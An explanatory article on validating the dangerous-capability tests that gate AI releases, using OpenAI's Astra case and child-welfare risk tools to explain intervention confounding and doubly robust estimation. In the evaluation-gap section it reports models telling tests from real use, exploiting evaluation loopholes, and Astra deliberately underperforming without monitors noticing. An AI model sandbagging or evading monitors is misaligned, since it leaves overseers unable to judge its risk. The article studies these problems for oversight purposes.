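# How to validate dangerous-capability evaluations that decide whether AI models are released

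## What a deployment gate is and why its errors are hard to see

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause great damage, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A deployment gate is a rule that ties a model's release, or the terms of its release, to the result of such a test. If the result is below a certain threshold, the company releases the model as usual. If it is above the threshold, the company adds safeguards (measures that reduce harm without removing the ability, such as a filter on dangerous requests), limits who may use the model, or withholds it.

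In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. Most of these efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a companion document that relates its own practices to the rules of California and the European Union. Gates have already changed how products reach the public. Multiple companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. (Failing to rule a danger out is weaker than finding it. Some flags of this kind will be false alarms even if the test is a good one.)

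A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and the ones discussed here cover fields where that ability could cause severe harm. A safety evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up. Deployment gates depend mostly on capability evaluations, and developers then use safety evaluations to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

### One model's passage through a gate

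OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 under rules it had set a year and a half earlier in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards while still developing it. OpenAI defines severe harm as a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

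Testing starts with automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached the level in question. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so the evaluations depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI uses the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might get out of the model later. The scores go to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside experts.

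On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score may partly reflect memory, since the answers to published problems could have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

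OpenAI had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. In the company's safety evaluations with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitored all of Astra's external tool use, and it had already said that the most advanced cyber functions would go first to a small group of testers. A model is a restricted case if the gate leads to a delay, added safeguards or limited access, and Astra had all three.

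The score was only one input to these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, on certain conditions, if another developer has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Two models with the same score could therefore face different restrictions, so a study that compares restrictions with outcomes evaluates the group's judgement as well as the test.

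### The policies in force in late 2026

OpenAI applied the 2025 framework to Astra, including the wording of the Critical threshold, but it is revising the framework. While Astra was still being tested, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the same day that the rewriting was under way. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so public release is now only one of the points at which a model can face a gate.

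Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. People disagree about how firmly the policy's third version binds the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin charges that this version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic also keeps a roadmap of dated goals for its protections. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one of these goals as complete in October 2026. The goal was to develop an automated method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined finds of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them.

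The policy also contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a developer reaches when such help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declares this threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. In a report dated one day earlier, Anthropic concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but cautioned that this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true. But a determination about models that do not yet exist is a forecast, and no score on a present-day test can directly confirm or refute it.

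The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has much the same structure. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, runs early-warning evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one, and reviews the case for safety before releasing a model that has reached one. Early warnings often rely on precursor evaluations, which test for an ability that developers expect to appear before the dangerous one.

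### Scoring a prediction

One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking an area of ability is that someone can build tests whose results "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This condition concerns predictive validity, which is how well a test result forecasts a later outcome of interest, called the criterion outcome. An employer can measure predictive validity by testing job applicants, hiring them and comparing their scores with the criterion outcome, their job performance a year later. For a gate, the natural criterion outcome is the severe harm the model would cause if the developer released it without restrictions.

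Suppose that one could know this outcome for 100 models. The numbers below are invented.

| | Harmful if released unrestricted | Harmless if released unrestricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the test flags, which in this table is 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 8 of 20, or 40%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that are harmful, 2 of 80, or 2.5%. A developer who lowers the threshold will flag more models. Sensitivity will then rise or stay the same, and precision will usually fall.

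Each threshold produces its own table. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarises them all. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the flag is the only score available and ties count as half, the table above gives an AUC of about 0.83.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On these figures, a test that assigned a 40% chance of harm to every flagged model and 2.5% to every other model would be perfectly calibrated. If it assigned 80% to the flagged models instead, its ranking of the models, and therefore its AUC, would be the same, but it would overstate the flagged models' chance of harm by a factor of two. That error matters to anyone deciding how much a safeguard is worth.

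OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall" (recall is also called sensitivity) in detecting whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A test could detect a dangerous ability very well and still predict harm poorly, because a model can have the ability without anyone ever using it to cause a disaster.

### Two possible outcomes, only one ever seen

Suppose a year passes after Astra's release and nobody uses it for a catastrophic cyberattack. That outcome is consistent with three explanations: the test was wrong and the model was never dangerous enough to matter, the test was right and the safeguards worked, or the model was dangerous and the world was lucky.

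Statisticians handle the difficulty by giving each case two potential outcomes. Y0 is what happens if the developer releases the model without restriction, and Y1 is what happens if the developer restricts it. Each equals 1 if severe harm follows and 0 if it does not. Write D = 1 for a restricted model and D = 0 for an unrestricted one. The outcome that the world records is then

Y = D × Y1 + (1 − D) × Y0

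Whichever value D takes, one of the two terms drops out, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same model over the same period. The unrestricted risk of a group of models is the mean of Y0 across the group. The gate's prediction and both columns of the table above refer to Y0, but Y0 never occurs for any model the gate acts on.

This goes wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. In the first, the restricted case still has an outcome, but the restriction has changed it. For example, a child-welfare agency flags a family as high-risk, a caseworker visits, the parents get help, and the child comes to no harm. The prediction looks like a false alarm in the agency's records, although it might have come true without the help. This is called intervention confounding, where acting on a prediction distorts the estimate of its validity.

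The invented table shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that the developer releases all 20 flagged models with safeguards, and that the safeguards prevent six of the eight disasters. The records then show only two harmful models among the 20 flagged, so precision appears to be 10% when it is really 40%. They show four harmful models in all, two of them flagged, so sensitivity appears to be 50% when it is really 80%. If the safeguards had prevented all eight disasters, both figures would be zero, and a useful test would look worthless because the safeguards had worked. Only the false omission rate stays accurate, because the gate does not affect the unflagged models.

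In the other, the restriction leaves no relevant outcome to observe. A judge who thinks that a defendant will not return for trial may detain him. The defendant then can't miss his court date, so no one can check the judge's prediction. Only released defendants have informative outcomes, and the judge released them because they seemed safer. This problem is called selective labels, because the decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. A company that withholds a model outright has the same problem. The flagged row of its table is blank, so it can't compute precision or sensitivity without an assumption about the missing cases.

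A gate that restricts every flagged model also violates positivity, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being left unrestricted. When positivity holds, a few high-scoring cases are left unrestricted, and their outcomes give some idea of what would have happened to the rest, but a strict gate leaves no such cases to observe.

AI gates produce both problems, sometimes with a single model. The public version of Astra has outcomes, but OpenAI's safeguards have altered them. Only selected testers can use its most advanced cyber functions, so those functions have so far had no outcomes among the people the gate is meant to stop. There are also far fewer cases than in courts or child welfare. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra is the first it has placed at Critical, so the flagged row for that threshold contains one model.

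### The evaluation gap

Even if every outcome were recorded, a test might predict poorly because a model behaves differently during testing than in use. Researchers call this the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In the table, this would move harmful models from the flagged row to the unflagged row, lowering sensitivity and raising the false omission rate.

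OpenAI found in adversarial testing that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the company's monitors catching it. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can hide an ability, not that it has done so without being told to. Even so, they make a low score weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

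Misses like these emerge slowly, though they should be the easier errors to find because an unflagged model is released without restriction and Y0 can then be observed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which evidence about risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, but acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. The wait is longer because the criterion outcome is rare. A model with a 5% chance per year of causing a disaster on the scale of OpenAI's definition would be extremely dangerous, but it would still have a 95% chance of getting through its first year without one.

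## Stating the prediction to be validated

It is hard to say what event would disprove the claim "The model is below the cyber threshold." OpenAI's High threshold covers models that "significantly" increase an existing risk. If criminals use a model rated below High to steal a billion dollars, the company can still say that the model's contribution was not significant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds little detail on how OpenAI works out the probability and severity behind its thresholds, and recommends explicitly estimating both for each route to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that predictions using words like "significantly" are hard to falsify, so they do little to improve later predictions. They propose stating the percentage chance that annual damage will exceed a given sum.

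A test score does not supply those numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) states that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk".

### The chain from score to harm

A high score leads to severe harm only if every link in a chain holds, and each link needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the capability | Repeat tests with stronger elicitation, and with new tasks whose answers the model cannot have memorised |
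| The capability helps a real actor | Trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools |
| Such an actor tries | Police and intelligence reports, and records of how people use released models |
| The attempt succeeds | Records of failed as well as successful attacks, and exercises against realistically defended targets |
| The harm is severe | Losses from past incidents, and estimates of how far the damage would spread |

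A developer's own tests bear mainly on the top two rows. The probabilities can be multiplied if each is conditional on the earlier links holding. If the groups most likely to attack are also the most skilled, an average success rate for all groups would understate the risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on the later links for nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small firms and hold their data to ransom. Without any help from AI, the estimate is

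10 groups × 200 attempts each × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

These figures are uncertain. The 200 is a compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The 350 was calculated by dividing the number of known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, because there is very little data on failed attacks. The plausible number of groups ranges from 1 to 40.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. The benchmarks also matched some steps poorly. For ransom negotiation, the team had to use a set of hacking puzzles, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files. They call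 their results illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts. The report is useful for validation mainly because a critic can dispute the number of groups without disputing the other numbers. That number affects the total as much as the success rate does, and no test of a model can measure it.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose that a developer reports an invented model to be "below the cyber threshold". A version that events could count against might read:

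> If the developer offers this model to the public for the twelve months from 1 March 2027, keeps its weights private and adds no safeguards against cyber misuse, there is a 0.2% chance that criminal groups without state backing will carry out a cyberattack that causes at least $100 billion in losses.

(The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.)

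The 0.2% comes from the chain. Say that 20 groups are willing and able to attack targets of that importance, and that each makes five attempts a year. With the model's help one attempt in 100 succeeds, and one success in 500 causes losses on that scale. Then

20 × 5 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.002

Strictly speaking, this is the expected number of such attacks, but for events this rare it nearly equals the probability of at least one. If only one attempt in 500 would succeed without the model, the chance of disaster without it is 0.04%, and the release adds 0.16 percentage points. If a developer has set its limit at 0.5%, its claim that the model is "below the threshold" now has a definite meaning.

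One year without a disaster would hardly test this claim, since the forecast gives such a year a 99.8% chance. One disaster would not strictly refute it either, but it would strongly favor a rival forecast of 10%, which gave the event 50 times the probability. The developer should therefore add forecasts about more common attacks. The ransomware scenario has 2,000 attempts a year and 128 successes. A forecast that the model will raise the success rate by half implies 192 successes, a difference that people could notice within a year if someone counted the attempts. This approach also assumes that small attacks are a good guide to catastrophic ones.

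It is also hard to predict a year of use from a test session. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) described how his team at Anthropic gathered statistics on single interactions with a model, simulated the hundreds of thousands that might occur in a year of deployment, and worked backwards to a threshold. He still considered the link between test results and a claim about a year's safety unsolved.

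### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The rewritten claim is about unrestricted risk, the mean of Y0. A developer that adds safeguards needs a separate forecast for Y1. Suppose safeguards deny attackers the model's help in nine out of ten attempts. The success rate then falls to 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.28%, and the chance of disaster falls to about 0.06%.

The two forecasts need different evidence. For unrestricted risk, testers need a version of the model that rarely refuses and an estimate of what attackers would do with full access to it. The cyber estimates by Murray and colleagues are forecasts of unrestricted risk, because they assume attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities. For risk with safeguards, the developer has to know how often real attackers get past the safeguards, how long they persist and whether they switch to another company's model.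 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is evidence about risk with safeguards, but it does not mean the safeguards prevent 91.5% of the harm. If every try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some published scores blend the two. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring dangerous capabilities, multiplies the share of harmful queries that a model answers by the severity of its answers. A very capable model that nearly always refuses can then score lower than a weak model that always complies, and a good jailbreak could reverse the order. The framework also reports the refusal rate alongside severity, because severity alone would not show how often a model complies. It measures the product in rubric points per query, which are not probabilities of real-world harm. *R-BED* (2026) multiplies the chance of a failure,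 the chance that harm follows after the deployment controls have acted, and the average severity. The result is a figure for risk with safeguards, though the paper does not present its formula as a validated forecasting model. The formula also needs a separate term for misuse, because it starts from a failure, and a model that competently helps a criminal has not failed in any technical sense.

After a restricted release, evaluators can test only the forecast that assumes safeguards. Even if the 0.06% forecast proved accurate, it would not show whether the 0.2% forecast without safeguards was right.

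### The test, the threshold and the decision

"The evaluation worked" can mean that the test, the threshold or the decision was sound. Validating the test means checking whether forecasts based on its scores match what happens. Validating the threshold means checking that the score that triggers a restriction corresponds to a 0.5% risk, and that 0.5% is a sensible limit given how bad each kind of error would be. Validating the decision means checking that restricting the model turned out better than the developer's other options.

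A success at one level can hide a failure at another. An accurate test does little good if the developer has set the threshold so high that dangerous models pass. A developer may also be right to restrict a model based on a worthless test, if the model happens to be dangerous and the safeguards are inexpensive.

### Why a danger is harder to rule out than to show

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a test system once can do that task under those conditions, but a failure shows only that the testers' methods did not bring out a success. To rule the ability out, testers would need to know every prompt, tool and bit of extra training that anyone might try later. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5%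 of a class of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

Statistical uncertainty makes the problem worse. If a model fails all 60 of its attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

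The chain complicates this asymmetry. A success in testing supports only the top of the table, so showing that a scenario is dangerous requires evidence for the other links too. Showing that the scenario is safe requires evidence that just one link is broken, and that link need not be the capability. But a verdict that the whole model is safe has to cover every scenario, including those nobody has thought of, while one dangerous scenario is enough to justify a restriction.

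A companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists what a developer has to assume before it treats a low score as reassuring. For an existing model there are three assumptions:

- **Threat modelling:** the evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- **Proxy validity:** a model that fails the test task, which stands in for the dangerous one, can't do the dangerous one by some other route.
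- **Adequate elicitation:** the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Forecasts about future models depend on seven assumptions. The evaluators must have covered the threats that the next models could exploit. Their tests must measure precursor abilities well and draw them out fully. Those abilities must be necessary for the dangerous ones, and the gap between the two must be wide enough to detect. The evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable and use it to make accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions for outside experts to review, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate.

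The rewritten claim does fairly well on this list because it is limited to criminal groups. Evaluators therefore have a definite standard, which is to find whatever those groups could find. They can also have advantages that the criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages mostly disappear if someone steals the weights, so the argument depends heavily on the words "keeps its weights private". A similar claim about harm from a model acting on its own would have far weaker support, because there is no human attacker to measure against and the model might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot robustly assess this kind of risk under current methods, and that they should not be the main basis for policy decisions.

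### Does a gate only have to beat the alternatives?

A defender of gates can reply that this requirement is too strict. A developer has to release, restrict or withhold its model, and an imperfect test is worth having if it leads to better choices than the developer would make without it. On the invented figures for 100 models, releasing everything leads to ten disasters, while using the gate leads to only two if restrictions always work. Withholding everything would prevent all ten, but it would also keep 90 harmless models from being released. By this standard, a low score only has to lower the probability that the model can do the dangerous task, not rule it out.

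Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this. They want developers to keep running evaluations, and they admit that they have no adequate replacement to propose. One of their recommendations, conservative red lines at which development would stop, depends on evaluation results.

So the reply is a good reason to run the tests and use them to choose between models, but not to announce that a model is safe, since a gate can be better than nothing and still pass a dangerous model. Whether a gate is better than the alternatives is also an empirical question, and answering it requires the same missing outcomes as before. A gate could even be worse than no gate, because a pass might lead the developer to drop precautions it would otherwise have taken. Barnett and Thiergart warn about this false sense of security. And if the most dangerous models are also the best at hiding what they can do, a low score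 might not even mean that danger is less likely.

### Writing the forecast down before release

If a prediction is vague, the developer and its critics can each remember it in whatever way suits them after a restricted release and a year with no known incidents. Suppose the developer had instead recorded its 0.2% and 0.06% figures, the expected number of attempts, and its assumption that safeguards would stop nine in ten of them. The 0.2% figure still couldn't be checked, but the company's logs and outside investigations could give some idea of whether the safeguards stopped close to nine in ten attempts.

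Murray and colleagues give the example, in their methodology paper, of a forecast that damage will rise tenfold. They write that a review is easy to carry out if no rise appears in the yearly figures. That is true only if the forecast specified the release terms, because otherwise the safeguards may explain why damage didn't rise.

Other industries routinely compare predicted with actual outcomes, and Ziosi and colleagues cite an international standard on risk assessment that stresses doing so. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they also describe, accepts risk estimates in formats ranging from a label such as "moderate", whose calibration nobody can check, to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

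Barnett and Thiergart note that forecasts of future models' capabilities have no track record yet, and that there may not be many generations of models in which to build one before models become dangerous. Each release without a recorded forecast is a missed chance to add to that record. They recommend that developers publish their assumptions unless doing so would point malicious actors to new methods of attack. If it would, a developer could instead leave a dated copy with an outside reviewer, who would open it when the forecast period ends.

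## Child-welfare risk tools and outcomes changed by intervention

A forecast recorded before release must still be compared with an outcome, and by then the safeguards will have changed that outcome. Child-welfare agencies have the same problem with thousands of families a year. They investigate the families that seem most dangerous, and an investigation can make a child safer. Their records are extensive enough that statisticians have developed a correction and tried it on real cases.

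### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. State law lets the county decide whether to investigate one large category of these reports (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A call screener makes that decision. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses the county's child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records.

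Scores run from 1 to 20, and each value covers 5% of cases, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5% for predicted risk. If a report concerns several children, the screener sees the highest score among them. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the technical account of the second version, describes the rules that came with it. If the score is above 17 and any child is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default in writing. If the score is below 11 and all the children are at least 12, the tool recommends dismissing the report. The first rule covers 24% of reports and the second 4%. For the rest, the screener gets a score but no recommendation.

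Version 1 combined two models. One predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The other predicted whether a child whose case the county had dismissed would be reported again within two years. The screener saw the higher score.

Version 2, which replaced it in late 2018, predicts only court-ordered removals. The county dropped the model of new reports for several reasons. Its high scores could reflect custody disputes, in which people call repeatedly about the same issue. It tended to overrepresent Black children, because the racial disparity is greatest at the reporting stage. And when the team compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the model of new reports seemed to add nothing to the removal model.

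### Why removal is an imperfect criterion

Allegheny County's model predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home, although the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. If a child suffers serious harm that nobody investigates, the case is counted as safe. A needless removal is counted as a correct prediction of danger. Help that makes a dangerous home safe also prevents the removal, so a correct high score then looks like a false alarm.

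Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that child-welfare risk models may predict "institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying risk to the child. An AI company would have the same problem if it validated a cyber test by counting the accounts it later banned, because the company itself decides whom to ban.

The other difficulty is that removal normally follows an investigation. The team had 82,211 records of children reported between April 2010 and July 2014, but it built and tested version 2 on only the 45,801 that screeners had chosen to investigate. The resulting AUC of 0.76 shows how well the tool ranks investigated children, although screeners use it to decide whom to investigate. (The AUC published for version 1 was slightly higher, but it was inflated because siblings could appear in both the training data and the test data.)

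In potential-outcomes notation, Y1 is what happens if the county investigates a family and Y0 is what happens if it does not. Screeners need to know Y0 because they are deciding whether it is safe to leave the family alone. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that data on removals can't identify Y0, because those data cover only investigated cases.

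### Three ways to evaluate one tool

Coston and colleagues chose a different outcome, whether the hotline received a new report within six months. This outcome has the faults that led the county to drop its own model of new reports, but it is available for dismissed cases as well as investigated ones.

To see what can then go wrong, suppose the hotline receives calls about 2,000 families, half with a long history of abuse reports and half with little history. Screeners investigate most of the first group and few of the second.

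| | Long history | Little history |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families investigated | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of a new report without investigation | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a new report after investigation | 10% | 5% |
| Families with a new report in the records | 150 | 185 |

Suppose a tool flags every family with a long history. An evaluator could check the flags in three ways, which give very different answers. The usual practice is to compare the flags with all recorded outcomes. The evaluator could instead use only the uninvestigated families, whose recorded outcome is Y0. The third option is a doubly robust estimate, which uses the uninvestigated families to estimate Y0 for everyone.

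| Evaluation | Average risk | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded outcomes | 17% | 15% | 45% |
| Uninvestigated families only | 24% | 60% | 25% |
| Doubly robust estimate | 40% | 60% | 75% |

The last row shows the true values in this example. The first row is wrong because investigations prevented most of the new reports that the flags predicted. The precision in the second row is correct, but the row makes the tool appear to miss most of the danger, because only 100 of the 1,000 uninvestigated families have a long history. That precision is correct only because the families within each group are alike. In real data, the flagged families that screeners don't investigate may be safer than the ones they do.

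### How the doubly robust estimate works

The estimate of unrestricted risk is the average, over all cases, of

s(X) + (1 − D) ÷ (1 − p(X)) × (Y − s(X))

X is everything recorded about the case, D is 1 if the county investigated and 0 if it did not, and Y is the recorded outcome. The first term, s(X), is the predicted chance of a new report without an investigation. A model trained on uninvestigated families makes this prediction for every case.

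The rest of the formula corrects it using Y − s(X), the amount by which the prediction missed. The factor 1 − D removes this correction for investigated families, because their Y doesn't reveal Y0. The propensity score, p(X), is the estimated chance that screeners would investigate a case like this one. Dividing by 1 − p(X) makes each uninvestigated family also represent similar families that the county investigated. If screeners investigate nine in ten families of some kind, each one they don't investigate counts ten times.

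Take the 1,000 families with a long history, and suppose the model puts their risk at 50% when it is really 60%. The 900 investigated families contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 450. Of the 100 uninvestigated families, 60 have a new report and contribute 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5 each. The other 40 contribute 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −4.5 each. The total is 450 + 330 − 180 = 600, so the estimated risk is 60%, as it should be. (A contribution of 5.5 or −4.5 makes no sense as one family's risk. Only the averages mean anything.)

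Suppose the model correctly puts the risk at 60%, but the evaluator wrongly thinks screeners investigate only eight in ten of these families. The weight is then 5 instead of 10, but the estimate doesn't change, because the prediction's overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The method is called "doubly robust" because the estimate is right if either the model of risk or the model of investigation is right. If both were wrong in these ways, the estimate would be 55%.

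The same quantity also gives the usual measures of accuracy. Its average over flagged cases estimates precision. Its total over flagged cases, divided by its total over all cases, estimates sensitivity. To check calibration, the evaluator averages it over cases with similar scores and compares the result with those scores.

### What the correction assumes

Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model, but not against missing information. Coston and colleagues rely on three assumptions.

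Consistency means that the recorded outcome for an uninvestigated family is its Y0, and that the decision about one family does not affect what happens to another. This assumption is reasonable for a hotline, since investigating one household is unlikely to change the outcome in another. It is less reasonable for AI models, because if a developer restricts one model, attackers may switch to a competitor's and change that model's outcome too.

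Exchangeability means that investigated and uninvestigated cases with the same recorded information had the same risk before any investigation. It fails if screeners act on something that affects the risk but is missing from the data. No one can test this assumption with the data alone. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable in Allegheny because the records there include the type of allegation and the call workers' ratings of risk and danger.

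A tool's designers can easily break this assumption by leaving information out of the training data. In a follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2021), Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova note that a tool may be unable to use what a caller said, because the agency's software can't process speech in real time. It may also be improper for the tool to use race, even if race influenced past decisions. Designers often leave such information out of the training data too. Suppose two families have identical records, but one caller describes fresh bruises. The screener investigates that family, so a model trained on uninvestigated families learns only from the safer one and underestimates the average risk of the two.

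Their remedy is to use the extra information during training and evaluation, and then build a final model that doesn't need it. They tried this on Allegheny data, predicting which families would be offered services if the county investigated. The estimated mean squared error fell from 0.290 to 0.248. The remedy requires a record of whatever influenced the screeners, which for an AI release decision would mean everything that influenced a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

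The third assumption, positivity, is that every kind of case has some chance of going uninvestigated. Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases where an investigation is nearly certain, because a screener who already knows what to do doesn't need a risk score. That is sensible for a hotline, but under a strict AI gate it would remove all the flagged models, whose risk the evaluator most wants to know.

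Estimates are also unreliable when positivity is only just satisfied. If screeners investigate 99% of a certain kind of family, each remaining family counts 100 times, so a single new report can change the result substantially. Allegheny's default for scores above 17 makes this more likely, though people do not always follow a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores but were unlikely to change their decisions to match them.

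The method also needs many cases to estimate how risk and decisions vary with the features of a case. Coston and colleagues had over 30,000 calls, far more than the number of models any AI developer has tested. A developer might have enough cases if it studied the individual accounts or requests that its safeguards block, but the results would concern those safeguards and not the decision to restrict a model.

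### How the standard check picked the worse model

Coston and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data on 100,000 cases, where they knew each case's outcome with and without treatment. Treatment cut the chance of a bad outcome by 90%. Riskier cases were more likely to receive it, and at the same level of risk, one group was more likely to receive it than the other. The rate of bad outcomes was 40% if nobody received treatment, 4% if everybody did, and 17% in the records. These figures imply a rate of about 32% among the untreated cases, so an evaluator who looked only at untreated cases would also underestimate the risk without treatment.

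The team compared an "observational" model, trained to predict recorded outcomes as most risk tools are, with a "counterfactual" model, trained to predict Y0. The counterfactual model predicted the true Y0 better, but the observational model scored better when checked against recorded outcomes. The doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth. This was an easy test, because the team had generated the data so that all three assumptions held.

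The results on the Allegheny calls followed the same pattern. The observational model did better when judged by recorded outcomes, and the counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk. The two performed about equally on uninvestigated families. In the doubly robust evaluation, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was well calibrated, while the observational model underestimated risk.

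The standard check went wrong because the observational model had correctly learned from the records that some kinds of dangerous family seldom have new reports, because the county usually steps in. In the invented example, such a model would give a 15% risk to families with a long history and 18.5% to the others. Both figures match the records exactly, so the correct forecasts, 60% and 20%, would look too high. But if screeners trusted the observational model and stopped investigating families with a long history, the share of those families with new reports would rise from 15% to 60%, and the model would no longer be accurate.

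Nobody knows the true Y0 for real families, so Coston and colleagues looked for other evidence that the doubly robust evaluation had picked the right model. After an investigation, social workers decide whether to offer services and whether to place the child outside the home. If they judge risk well, the families whose children they remove should have the highest risk, and the families that screeners dismissed should have the lowest. The counterfactual model's scores followed this order, but the observational model classified more cases as high-risk among the dismissed families than in any other group.

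Screeners were investigating about half of all calls. If they had investigated the half with the highest observational scores, they would have missed nearly 50% of the cases in which the county later removed a child, about as many as if they had chosen at random. Using the counterfactual scores, they would have caught 73% of those cases. The observational model predicted removal with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model with an AUC of 0.62.

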